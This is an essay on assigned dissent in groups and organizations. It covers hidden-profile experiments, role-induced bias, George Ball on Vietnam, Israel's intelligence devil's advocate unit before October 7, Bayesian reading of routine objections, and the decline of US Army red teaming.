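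In the videotaped discussions, the disagreeing groups talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the like-minded groups, and mentioned 71 percent of the available information instead of 54 percent. They also returned more often to points they had already mentioned. One like-minded group did not discuss the candidates, because its members stated their preferences and found that they agreed. The disagreeing groups hired C more often because they talked about C more.

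Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 but did not find it. They tried to create disagreement by giving group members conflicting information, but members did not always form the intended preferences. By a later estimate, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinion. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they thought and grouping them accordingly.

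That solution is hard to use outside a laboratory, because a company can't choose a new board for each decision and seldom knows in advance what everyone thinks. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore called for substitutes that would have the same effect in groups with fixed membership. An assigned advocate is the obvious candidate.

### Assigned advocates on the same kind of problem

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, gave 28 groups of three students four decisions in a row, such as which apartment to rent or whom to hire as a professor. The first three were hidden profiles. Half of the groups talked freely. In the other half, each member had to argue for one of the three options, regardless of their own view, and the members switched options every three minutes. After nine minutes, each member had argued for all three options,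 and the group had four minutes to talk freely and decide.

The advocacy groups mentioned more of the available information than the others, and they got better with practice. In the first round they brought up 37 percent of the facts that only one member knew, and by the fourth they brought up 49 percent. The free discussion groups showed no such improvement.

The advocacy groups did not make reliably better decisions than the others. Groups of both kinds solved only 7 percent of the hidden profiles, while guessing would have solved 33 percent. In 74 of the 81 discussions where the researchers could make a prediction, the group chose whatever most or all of its members had preferred beforehand. No group discovered the correct option unless at least one member had favored it at the start.

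In terms of the three shares from the valley example, the procedure brought more of the relevant facts into the discussion (*r*) but did not get the group to act on them (*w*). An earlier experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt suggests why. They gave people the misleading subset of facts that one group member would hold, then a written record of a fictional discussion containing all the facts. Most people kept their original choice, even though they had no group to please, and they rated the facts that supported it as more credible and more important. Most people who read the same record without first forming a preference chose correctly.

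The failure of the advocacy groups is not conclusive, because with 14 groups in each condition, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement. It also used a harder problem than the airline experiment. Each student in the airline experiment saw a wrong candidate with two more good points than bad and a right candidate with as many good points as bad. In the advocacy experiment, the most tempting wrong option had four more good points than bad. In 64 of the 84 hidden profile discussions, all three members had privately preferred that option. These groups had a great deal of assigned dissent and almost no real disagreement, which is when an organization would most want an advocate to work.

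Assigned dissent worked better on an easier problem. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, used one of Stasser's murder mysteries, in which each member has clues that the group must combine to identify the culprit. Groups with one member told to play devil's advocate reached better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction as opposed to disagreement about the case. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive argument, which are probably the teams that need it least.

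The two experiments also used different roles. The murder mystery groups had one general skeptic, while everyone in the advocacy groups had to argue for options on a list. The skeptic may have been more useful because the role did not tie anyone to an option. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Schweiger's studies support using devil's advocates, while the 2002 experiment with employees and managers casts doubt on them. Both results can be right, because Schweiger compared assigned dissent with consensus, and the later experimenters compared it with real disagreement. An assigned advocate can be better than no dissent and still be a poor substitute for a colleague who thinks the plan is wrong.

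An organization that already has a real dissenter should not expect a devil's advocate to replace that person. If it has none, appointing an advocate is probably worthwhile, but the hidden profile results are a reason to expect only a modest benefit.

The studies also measured different things. The Berkeley award experiment counted thoughts, and the 2002 study looked at which information groups sought. The 2006 study looked at which facts people mentioned and whether the group chose correctly, while Schweiger's studies rated the quality of the recommendations. The advocacy experiment shows that groups can improve the discussion without improving the choice, so broader thinking may not lead to a fairer search, or a fairer search to a better choice.

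Discussion still has some bearing on the choice, however. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden profile studies in 2012 and found that groups made better decisions when they shared more of their members' unique information. Nicholson and colleagues give the correlation as 0.56, which is large for this research. But a correlation across groups doesn't show that making a group share more will improve its decisions. Groups with weak or divided opinions may both share more and be easier to persuade. A procedure that forces a group with firm opinions to share more doesn't weaken those opinions.

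Another reason Schweiger's results look better than those of the advocacy experiment is that, as Greitemeyer and colleagues point out, every member of a group in the earlier studies of structured challenge had the same information about the problem. An advocate could therefore help just by making each person think harder about what they already knew, and a manager working alone might have got the same benefit from a written critique. The researchers worry that assigned dissent may help groups mainly with decisions that don't need a group.

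If they are right, the commander's challenge procedure should work reasonably well when the weakness of the night march is visible in the briefing and people have merely overlooked it. It will work less well when one officer knows about the bridge, another knows about the negotiations, and neither realizes that the other's information matters.

### What the advocate does with the role

An advocate who predicts that a plan will fail is probably more useful if they also raise something the group hasn't considered, though this is harder to do. In the murder mystery experiment, the researchers asked advocates to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. Roberto (2012) told a reader in the comments on his blog post *Devil's Advocates* that the researchers did not observe what the advocates then did. He added that in his other research, advocates were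 more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones. A blog comment is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with some of the experiments.

Stone and his colleagues sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see a problem from several angles and connect them. Groups of low scorers that had a devil's advocate made poorer recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. This may be because a critique leaves the group with a plan to repair, whereas a counter-plan gives them an alternative to choose.

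Tone may matter as well. De Dreu and Weingart report that disagreement before a discussion improves group decisions, but that the benefit quickly disappears when the conflict intensifies. If an officer tells the commander that the allied unit may leave and that a company of the brigade's own troops could hold the pass, the commander can easily accept the objection without abandoning the plan. Attacking the staff's competence would instead give them a reason to defend every part of the plan.

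### Advocates who come to believe their case

Assigned and authentic dissent begin to overlap if people come to believe what their role requires them to argue, and there is evidence that they do.

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine they were interns for either the prosecution or the defense, with the side chosen at random. The case concerned an employee accused of stealing money from the company safe, and the evidence was mixed. For example, a technician was 95 percent sure he had seen the man hurrying out of the accountant's office, but someone else saw him shortly after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in time. The students spent 20 minutes outlining an argument for their side.

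After the role ended, the experimenters asked the students to predict how a real German court had decided the case and promised €5 to anyone who got it right. The students no longer had any reason to favor their side, but 64 percent of the former prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defense interns. On average, the prosecution interns put the chance that the man was guilty at 66 percent, and the defense interns at 50 percent.

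In a second experiment, Engel and Glöckner raised the prize to €100, which they paid to one in ten of those who predicted correctly. The students took longer to answer, but the gap was about the same, at 56 percent against 40 percent. The differences in both experiments are imprecise, and neither would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if the researchers had not assumed that the role could push people in only one direction. But the two experiments had similar results, and the students' ratings of the evidence show more clearly what was happening.

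Before they heard about the case, the students had rated the same kinds of evidence in everyday stories unrelated to crime, and they rated the evidence again at the end. On a scale from −500 to 500, the prosecution interns marked down the evidence of innocence by 125 points on average, and the defense interns marked down the evidence of guilt by 55. Both sides hardly changed their ratings of the evidence that helped them. The shift in these ratings accounted for the difference in predictions, but what the students chose to look up while preparing did not.

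An officer who spends an afternoon writing the case against the night march may therefore come to sincerely doubt the allied unit. This could make the challenge stronger, because someone who half believes an objection will probably look harder for support and give up less easily when the planners push back. The rotating advocates in the 2006 experiment had only three minutes on each option, and the researchers rotated them partly to keep them from identifying with the option they were defending. If advocates need to believe their case to be effective, the rotation may have prevented that belief.

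It is less clear that listeners would respond. In the Berkeley management experiment, an advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere did no better than the others. The commander may also reasonably discount a belief that the officer formed while arguing an assigned side. The officer would probably have come to believe the opposite if assigned the other side, so the conversion is very weak evidence about the plan.

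The effect also makes the advocate a worse judge. If a commander takes the officer aside after the meeting and asks for an honest opinion, the role will already have biased it. The staff who had to present and defend the first plan are biased in the same way, and they may have spent days on it. Assigning an advocate partly offsets a bias that the organization created by assigning people to support the plan.

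Time may weaken the effect. In both experiments, the half of the students who took longest over their predictions showed no reliable bias. Either thinking longer corrects the bias, or less biased people take longer to decide; Engel and Glöckner do not claim to know which. Other research suggests that such shifts in how people weigh evidence fade. If so, a staff officer would soon recover from playing devil's advocate once, but might not have time to recover between weekly sessions.

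None of these experiments can show what happens when someone keeps the role for that long. Engel and Glöckner's students were in the laboratory for about an hour, the airline experiment took about 100 minutes, and the four decisions with rotating advocates took two and a half hours. Even Schweiger's managers, whom the researchers followed as they gained experience, were still learning the procedure. The procedures worked better with practice over these short periods, but nobody had time to get bored with the advocate, learn which objections were safe to ignore, or notice that the favored plan nearly always turned out well.

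## Standing dissenters who were heard and changed nothing

We have to turn to history to see what happens when someone keeps the role of challenger for months or years. George Ball in Lyndon Johnson's administration, the devil's advocate unit of Israeli military intelligence and the red team at US Central Command all had a recognized role as dissenters. Each raised an objection that later events supported, and each time the people in charge carried on as before.

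### George Ball's turn to speak

Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the war in Vietnam before anyone asked him to. In 1961, according to *Account of an unlikely return*, he warned President Kennedy that the plans under discussion would put 300,000 American soldiers in the country within five years. Kennedy told him he was "crazier than Hell". About 385,000 American soldiers were in Vietnam by the end of 1966.

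*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes the "domestication of dissenters" under Johnson. James Thomson had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. He wrote that once Ball began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and periodically asked him to make his case as the war escalated. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him "my favorite dove", and Thomson admits that he enjoyed it.

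Nobody had to plan this arrangement. The dissenter wanted to stay in the group, and the others wanted a clear conscience. Giving the dissenter a regular turn to speak satisfied both without changing the policy, so neither had much reason to end it.

Thomson also describes an "effectiveness" trap. Officials hold back an objection today to save their influence for a more important argument later, but when that argument comes, they have the same reason to hold back. Some doubters ended up defending the war to the public because their superiors thought they would be best at calming its critics. One White House colleague who had worked on Indochina since 1954 spent three-quarters of his time on this. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and lost a fight to add a question mark to the title.

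Thomson saw much of this himself, but he was guessing about Ball's feelings, and he concedes that the war might have grown faster if Ball had kept quiet. He also blames many other things, above all exhaustion among officials who had been in their jobs for four to seven years. Johnson may also have listened to Ball, weighed his case against the advice of nearly all his other senior advisers, and disagreed, in which case Ball's dissent was not a mere ritual.

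The role of devil's advocate may even have helped Ball keep talking. According to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, Desmond FitzGerald, a CIA operations chief, told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that he doubted the official data, and McNamara later ordered, "Don't ever let that man in here again." Ball could still send Johnson a memo against the war on July 1, 1965, but four weeks later Johnson announced that he was raising American forces from 75,000 to 125,000.

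Ball resembles the sincere advocate in the Berkeley management experiment, who did no better than the insincere ones. But this doesn't show that Ball's role weakened his argument, since Kennedy had brushed him aside before he had that role.

### Several advocates instead of one

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed a more demanding arrangement than a single designated objector. Under *multiple advocacy*, the president ensures that each serious option has an advocate and compensates for differences in the advocates' resources. Someone also has to watch for breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice. George identified nine kinds of breakdown in earlier American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation.

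He wanted the president's national security adviser to look after the process, and thought the adviser should then give up several other tasks, including recommending policies and defending them in public. In 1965 the adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was himself arguing for bombing North Vietnam, which would have made it hard for him to run a fair debate.

Multiple advocacy would have given Ball a staff and access to the military's figures, so that he could test the Pentagon's case as well as state his own. It might also have given him allies, but the government had few people left who could have filled these positions. Thomson reports that the purges of the McCarthy years had stripped the State Department's Far East bureau of its best China experts, and that as Vietnam became more important, optimistic "can-do guys" replaced the increasingly pessimistic specialists. In a meeting in late 1964, someone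 asked what would happen if six weeks of air strikes failed to bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table, and was told that another four weeks would do it. Nobody in the room had the standing or the knowledge to reject that answer.

George based his proposal on a diagnosis of past decisions, so it lacks the support a controlled comparison would provide. Giving advocates equal resources can also make a weak option look as respectable as a strong one. A president who has heard several well-staffed advocates can still ignore all but one of them.

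### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel had a chance to build something like multiple advocacy after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked and Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, failed to give warning. A commission of inquiry under the judge Shimon Agranat blamed the failure largely on Aman's dominance over intelligence assessment. According to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025), the commission wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser from outside the military. It also wanted the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to have analysts who could compete with Aman's. Most of these reforms did not last, which Roll blames on inertia, resistance from Aman and a lack of interest among politicians.

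The devil's advocate unit, which sat inside Aman and took no authority away from it, did last. American officials noticed the same pattern when they considered creating a challenge office after the 1973 war. Their 1974 study, quoted in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023), found that the options "least likely to have a real impact" were generally the most acceptable to managers.

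The unit's official name is the Control Department. Israelis also call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite seems to be true". The fullest account of it is *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza. The army's publishing house, Maarachot, published the book, and Sternberg once headed the unit, so it is a sympathetic insider account, but the three could draw on internal documents.

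The function began in 1974 within Aman's research organization, and an order of March 1984 made it a separate department. On paper, it had a stronger position than most challengers. Its head was traditionally a colonel who reported to the chief of Aman rather than to the chief of research, whose work the unit criticized. The unit could question an accepted assessment, write an opposing one or examine an unlikely scenario. According to a Daily Alert summary of a Toronto Star article by William Kaplan, it could also obtain any intelligence it needed, and its reports "cannot be ignored".

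Relations with the researchers were often tense. According to the archive list in the Maarachot history, the unit issued a paper in October 1984 warning against options that Aman was discussing, and six days later the officer in charge of research replied with one titled "Proportions". The history acknowledges that many people have doubted the unit's value, including heads of the research organizations. Shlomo Kashi, a former officer of the unit, says in it that the unit was much less able to persuade than to analyze. Its positions rested on hypotheses, and people used this against it in discussions.

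The unit also depended heavily on its head's relationship with the chief of Aman. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the book for the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, reports that the unit was more effective when the chief trusted its head. This is plausible, but trust and influence are hard to tell apart in hindsight, because a chief who follows someone's advice will seem to have trusted them. Michael also writes that a unit that exists to unsettle researchers damages its relations with them, and may then miss the meetings and information it needs to make well-informed objections.

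Tamir Hayman, who headed Aman from 2018 to 2021, turned the department into a civilian body. By 2023 it reportedly consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from an American defense research institute, cites Israel's Channel 12 for that figure. The evidence for Hayman's decision is stronger because it comes from a history based on Aman's own records.

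Aman had not rejected the idea of a devil's advocate. Aman's chief gave the book a prize for creative thinking in 2022, and the authors thank Aharon Haliva, who headed Aman on October 7, 2023, for supporting its publication.

### The warnings of September 2023

Israel's political and military leaders believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the military's devil's advocate unit disputed this in the weeks before October 7, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which summarizes a Channel 12 report. On October 7, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

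In written notes sent on September 21 and 26, he argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He says the notes went to all decision-makers in the military and the political leadership. He also made the argument in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on September 26, and repeated it the next day at a weekly discussion before the chief of Aman.

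These details come from a letter that the officer wrote on December 3, two months after the attack, and that reached a television channel. He had good reason to stress how clear his warnings had been, but the dates and occasions are specific enough for others to check. Hanauer and Connell accept them, though they don't provide independent confirmation because they rely on the same report.

The warning was less precise than it looks now. A "confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which Israel had been through many times. The headline of the Channel 12 report suggests that the officer also imagined attacks and kidnapping attempts, but the reasons quoted from his letter are all diplomatic. A reader of those reasons would have expected trouble but not known what to prepare for.

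Hanauer and Connell's conclusion that nobody appeared to take heed may be slightly too strong. Amit Saar, the head of Aman's research division, says he drafted an urgent letter warning that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas all saw an opportunity in Israel's political divisions and the army's low readiness. He had permission to send it to the prime minister after the holiday of Simchat Torah, but Hamas attacked on the holiday. If his account is accurate, the man whose assessments the unit existed to challenge was becoming worried too, though there is no way to tell whether the unit influenced him.

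In the early hours of October 7, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly ordered Aman to go over its information again and question the prevailing view. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. By then Aman had employed people to produce alternative analyses for almost fifty years.

People who had no formal duty to object fared no better than the officer who did, so his role may not fully explain the failure. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas was rehearsing a captured plan for a mass assault, and a lieutenant colonel answered, "It sounds imaginary to me". Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported people with maps examining the fence, and one commander threatened a soldier with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". JNS's *IDF knew weeks before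 Oct. 7 of Hamas plan to take 200* cites Israeli media reports of a September 19 memo from the army's Gaza Division about preparations for a cross-border attack and the seizure of at least 200 hostages.

These people were authentic dissenters, with better evidence about how Hamas would attack than the devil's advocate seems to have used. His position got him a hearing from the chief of Aman, while a border soldier could be threatened for speaking to her own commander. His office raised the chance that an objection would reach the decision-makers (*r*) but apparently not the chance that they would act on it (*w*).

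A larger unit might have connected the diplomatic argument to the drills, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff would have convinced leaders who were so sure of their view. Those leaders also had political reasons to keep it. Roll points out that the belief that Hamas was deterred supported the government's Palestinian strategy, and Stein (2024) partly attributes the surprise to leaders' worldviews and the priorities that follow from them. To accept the officer's warning, the leaders would have had to question a policy as well as an intelligence assessment.

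### What investigators and insiders said afterward

The army published parts of its internal review in February 2025, and these are stronger evidence of the main failure than the leaks are. As Roll summarizes them, Aman's belief that Hamas was deterred kept its officers from reading the signs correctly. Contrary information was available even in the last hours, but they didn't use it to question their assumptions. In March 2025 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published parts of its own review and admitted that it had largely misread the signals. Both organizations were investigating themselves, and by June 2025 the government had not appointed a state commission of inquiry.

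Dozens of intelligence reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, complained to the state comptroller. In a letter reported in Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, they alleged that Aman had repeatedly silenced alternative views and that, even after the attack, it had built no system to make sure dissent was heard. They asked for a critical oversight body within the army. Aman already had a body whose purpose was to criticize its assessments, so the reservists either thought it too weak to count or wanted something quite different.

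In *הדרך אל הכישלון המודיעיני* ("The Road to the Intelligence Failure"), Asaf Heller, a reserve colonel, offers an explanation that goes back further. He argues that over several decades Aman blurred the line between collecting information and analyzing it, and concentrated on technology and tactical operations while neglecting the methods of strategic assessment. If he is right, this would have made the devil's advocate's work harder. Michael mentions that researchers' arguments were often too vague, or too mixed up with one another, for the unit to attack.

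### Agreement without a procedure

The red team at Central Command got further than the Israeli officer. In 2013 the planners conceded that Afghan forces might not hold and that Bashar al-Assad might stay in power in Syria, but according to Gerber, they had no procedure for using either point.

The military had created red teams to raise objections like the Afghan one. After the invasion of Iraq, commanders listed their planning mistakes, and one of these, overestimating Iraq's security forces, helped persuade them to adopt red teaming. Ten years later, planners again relied on the strength of a partner's army. The red team identified the problem, but the plan was still based on the same assumption.

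The Israeli unit had reached the same conclusion about Syria two years before. In a paper dated July 3, 2011, listed in the Maarachot history, it predicted that Assad would survive the crisis by leading reforms. He stayed in power for 13 years, but he did it by force, with Russian and Iranian help, so a commander who had believed the paper would have been badly wrong about the war.

Gerber remembers commanders and planners struggling with uncomfortable analysis even when they could see it was valid. They asked whether they had time for it and whether constant challenge would damage cooperation. Some also asked what the point was if the system could not accommodate another plan. She has good answers to the first two questions, but the third is harder because, by her own account, the system could not accommodate one.

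The planners may have been sincere when they agreed. A planner can think there is a 20 percent chance that the Afghan army will collapse and still leave the main plan alone, since the army will probably hold. But the 20 percent matters when deciding whether to prepare a second plan. If preparing it takes one unit of effort, and having it ready during a collapse would save a hundred, it is worth preparing whenever the chance of collapse is above 1 percent. Someone only had to ask the planners whether to prepare a second plan, not persuade them that their assumption was wrong, but nobody's job required asking.

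A contingency plan might not have changed much. Central Command did not decide when the international mission in Afghanistan would end, and a plan written in 2013 would have needed regular revision to be useful in 2021. Realistically, the red team could at most have improved preparation for a collapse.

### What to infer from someone whose job is to object

Sincerity was not enough for Ball or the Israeli officer to change anything, although a popular lesson from such stories is that organizations should choose challengers who believe what they say. Ball had believed his argument since 1961, and the officer appears to have believed his warning, as he repeated it four times within a week.

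Hindsight misleads us about how much leaders should listen to their devil's advocates, since we know about these warnings because they came true. When a standing dissenter warns of a war that doesn't happen, the press has no reason to publish his letters. In 2008 the head of the Israeli unit reportedly said that its contrary assessments had rarely been right, and mentioned Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 as an exception. Intelligence signals can also be false alarms. Hours before the October 7 attack, Israeli intelligence learned that Hamas fighters had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done this before, and Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that each time it had turned out to be an exercise, although this time there were far more cards.

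American intelligence officials saw in 1974 that people who listen to a devil's advocate may not know what to do with the argument. One asked what anyone could do after hearing another position: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, complained that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it would be rash to assume they always are.

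Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 1 percent chance is odds of 1 to 99. When an objection arrives, the listener should update as follows:

odds after the objection = odds before × *L*

*L* = P(objection if the assessment is wrong) / P(objection if the assessment is right)

*L*, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more often the objection comes when there is something to object to than when there isn't. If a unit has to object to every assessment, both probabilities are 1, so *L* is 1 and the objection doesn't change the odds, as with the staff officer who had orders to object.

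Suppose a large attack occurs in one month out of every hundred, and a unit can warn at the start of each month. The invented numbers below illustrate how much depends on the unit's habits.

| The unit's habit | Warns before an attack | Warns before a quiet month | *L* | Chance of attack after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| Usually warns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
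| Seldom warns | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9% |

Warnings from the unit that always warns are useless as signals, even though it never misses an attack. The unit that seldom warns misses half of all attacks, but when it does warn, an attack is about nine times as likely as before. Israeli leaders needed to know which kind of unit they had to decide how to react in September 2023. Four warnings in a week would have been alarming from someone who rarely insisted, but not from someone who argued this way about every front. The Times of Israel's account gives no count of his earlier warnings.

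A sincere dissenter's objection can also have a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that it is equally likely whether the proposal is good or bad. By 1965, everyone around Johnson knew that Ball would oppose the next escalation, whatever it was, so his opposition didn't show whether that step was worse than the one before. They could believe he was sincere and still learn nothing from the fact that he objected. That fact is informative only if the dissenter would sometimes stay silent, and an official role makes silence harder.

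The reasons given for a routine objection can still be evidence. A report that the allied commander in the valley is negotiating with the enemy is equally strong evidence whether it comes from an officer with orders to object or from anyone else. The Israeli officer's quoted reasons were weaker evidence because the Saudi talks were already in the news. He offered a new interpretation of facts his readers knew, and those who had already interpreted them differently could easily keep their view.

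Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, which four statements of one argument are not. If the unit's warning had a ratio of 10, reports of unusual drills had a ratio of 5, and the two were independent, together they would raise a 1 percent chance to about 34 percent. The unit's argument was about why Hamas might want a confrontation, while the sergeant and the border soldiers had seen what Hamas was practicing. Hanauer and Connell found that Aman left its dissenters outside any formal analytic process, so nobody had the task of combining the two.

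The Maarachot history rejects judging the unit by how often it is right. It argues that if the unit's assessments were more accurate than the researchers', Aman ought to replace the entire research organization with this small department. Michael quotes the history's alternative, that the unit succeeds by encouraging competition over how to interpret events. The history is right that a good challenger will usually be wrong. About ten of every eleven warnings in the last row of the table are false alarms, yet the unit in that row is still extremely useful, unlike the one in the first row. Accuracy matters even for a unit that is wrong most of the time, and listeners can't tell the two units apart if nobody keeps track of it.

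Whether a 9 percent chance justifies a response depends on how burdensome the response is. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to fight on October 7, said that an hour's warning would have been enough to put the local security squads on alert, close the approach roads and have all his soldiers outside and equipped. At the rates in the last row, the unit would trigger such an alert about once every 18 months. That seems a small burden for a chance to stop a massacre, though a unit that also watches Lebanon, Syria, Iran and the West Bank would trigger many more alerts.

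In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson suggested to William Colby, the director of central intelligence, that he appoint a devil's advocate only for selected papers, such as those on which a mistake would seriously harm American interests. This would have reserved assigned objections for cases in which even a small chance of error was worth acting on, though it would not have made them better evidence that a paper was wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision about the proposal.

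## How a review function keeps its form and loses its effect

Israel's devil's advocate unit had reportedly shrunk to almost nothing by 2023, but it still had its name and its place in military intelligence. Sociologists call this kind of gap *decoupling*. An organization's formal procedure no longer matches what its people do, or what they do no longer produces the result they want. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

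### Why organizations adopt checks and then leave them alone

In the 1970s, researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that people broke rules and didn't carry out some decisions, yet the organizations kept adding rules and offices. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, attributed this growth to outsiders' expectations. Courts, legislatures, professions and the public all have ideas about what a responsible organization looks like. An organization that fits those ideas finds it easier to get money and avoid blame, whether or not its procedures work. Using an accepted technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

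A challenge procedure can lose its effect within a few years while keeping its form. Suppose a campaign goes badly and an inquiry finds that nobody questioned the plan. Legislators demand a safeguard, so the army orders every brigade to have one officer argue against each plan before the commander decides. Headquarters checks compliance by counting signed forms, since they are the easiest thing to count. Then, in one brigade, the officer who did the job well moves on. The replacement already has a full-time job and can't see the planning system's data, but headquarters keeps receiving signed forms.

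Headquarters could send someone to watch, but Meyer and Rowan give reasons why it often won't. Close inspection puts failures on record and shows people that their superiors don't trust them. Everyone is more comfortable assuming that colleagues are doing their jobs. Organizations also tend to choose goals they can't fail to meet, so hospitals count the patients they treat rather than those they cure. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees mostly go along with this, because accepting a credential is less trouble than checking the work behind it.

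Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought that people in decoupled organizations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether such organizations do worse overall. They also supported their theory only with examples. They proposed tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, but did not carry them out.

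A simpler reason the decline goes unnoticed is that even a working challenge rarely changes a decision. On the earlier figures, three plans in a hundred are seriously flawed and one in eight of those is corrected, so a brigade that makes 100 decisions a year would see an average of one correction every 32 months. If the officer loses half the preparation time and raises half as many strong objections as a result, the average becomes one every 64 months. A commander who stays for two years would have a 47 percent chance of seeing no correction under the better procedure and a 69 percent chance under the worse one. Few commanders could tell from experience that the challenge had lost half its value, and the completion rate would not reveal the loss because it would stay at 100 percent.

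Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied the same preference for things that are easy to check. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) traced the spread of medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Critics have complained for decades that these audits make people care more about the procedure than its purpose, but the number of audits keeps rising. His 2019 paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that organizations rearrange their work to leave a trail an auditor can follow, and that people who produce the trail every day come to treat it as the facts about their performance. In the brigade, the officer would learn to raise objections that fit the form's boxes and that the planners can answer in one line.

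Power doesn't conclude that records are bad. People easily neglect a goal that leaves no record, and recording it can make it visible enough to defend. For example, if the form had a column for the objections the commander accepted, a challenger whom everyone ignored could point out that it was blank.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two ways a procedure can fail. In *policy–practice decoupling*, people don't follow the rule, as when the officer signs the form without having said anything. In *means–ends decoupling*, people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose, as when the officer argues against every plan for ten minutes and the commander never changes one. They think means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more serious problem, because outside pressure now makes it harder to ignore a rule openly.

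Stricter enforcement may help when the officer says nothing, which an inspector can discover by sitting in on the meeting. When the officer speaks every time without effect, stricter enforcement only makes more people spend more time on a useless exercise. Bromley and Powell warn of this waste, and of organizations that keep reforming because they can't see which activities produce results.

### American red teams on paper and in practice

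The US Army opened its red team school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly, and deliberately gave it a dull name, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. Bryce Hoffman, who took the three-month course in 2015 with eleven Army officers and one from the Air Force, describes it in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). The students read everything from Clausewitz to cognitive psychology and practiced techniques such as the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why. Hoffman now sells red team training, which is a reason to discount his high opinion of the school somewhat.

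Red teams entered the official manuals later. In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a doctrine note on command red teams, which recommended them as a way to challenge assumptions and as "a check against complacency and surprise", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. A later edition of the Joint Chiefs' main planning manual, *Joint Planning*, added an appendix on red teams.

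Commands were already doing little of this work at about the time the 2016 note appeared. Micah Zenko had published a book on red teaming in late 2015 and spent the next six months talking about it to officers, officials and executives. His *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* reports that many military commands assigned a large number of analysts to think like the enemy, but "no more than a handful" to look for holes in the command's own campaign plan. Senior leaders praised dissent in general but rarely encouraged it in their own organizations. After every talk, junior officers and employees told Zenko they wished they could red team their institutions. When he followed up, none reported having done it.

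Zenko was reporting conversations, and people who approach a speaker after a talk are probably more frustrated than their colleagues. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole decline to the school's closure, because the school was open and the doctrine was still growing at the time. Hoffman blames the first Trump administration's dislike of analysis that contradicted the president. That may have hastened the end, but Zenko saw the problem before Trump took office.

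In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would stop funding it from October 1, 2021, and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. French said the military would then lose its ability to train red teamers. David Barno, a retired three-star general, objected in Army Times' *Shuttering Asymmetric Warfare Group and Red Team is the wrong direction* (2020). The Army was also closing two units that looked for new threats and quick technical fixes, and Barno thought cutting all three would make the Army less nimble.

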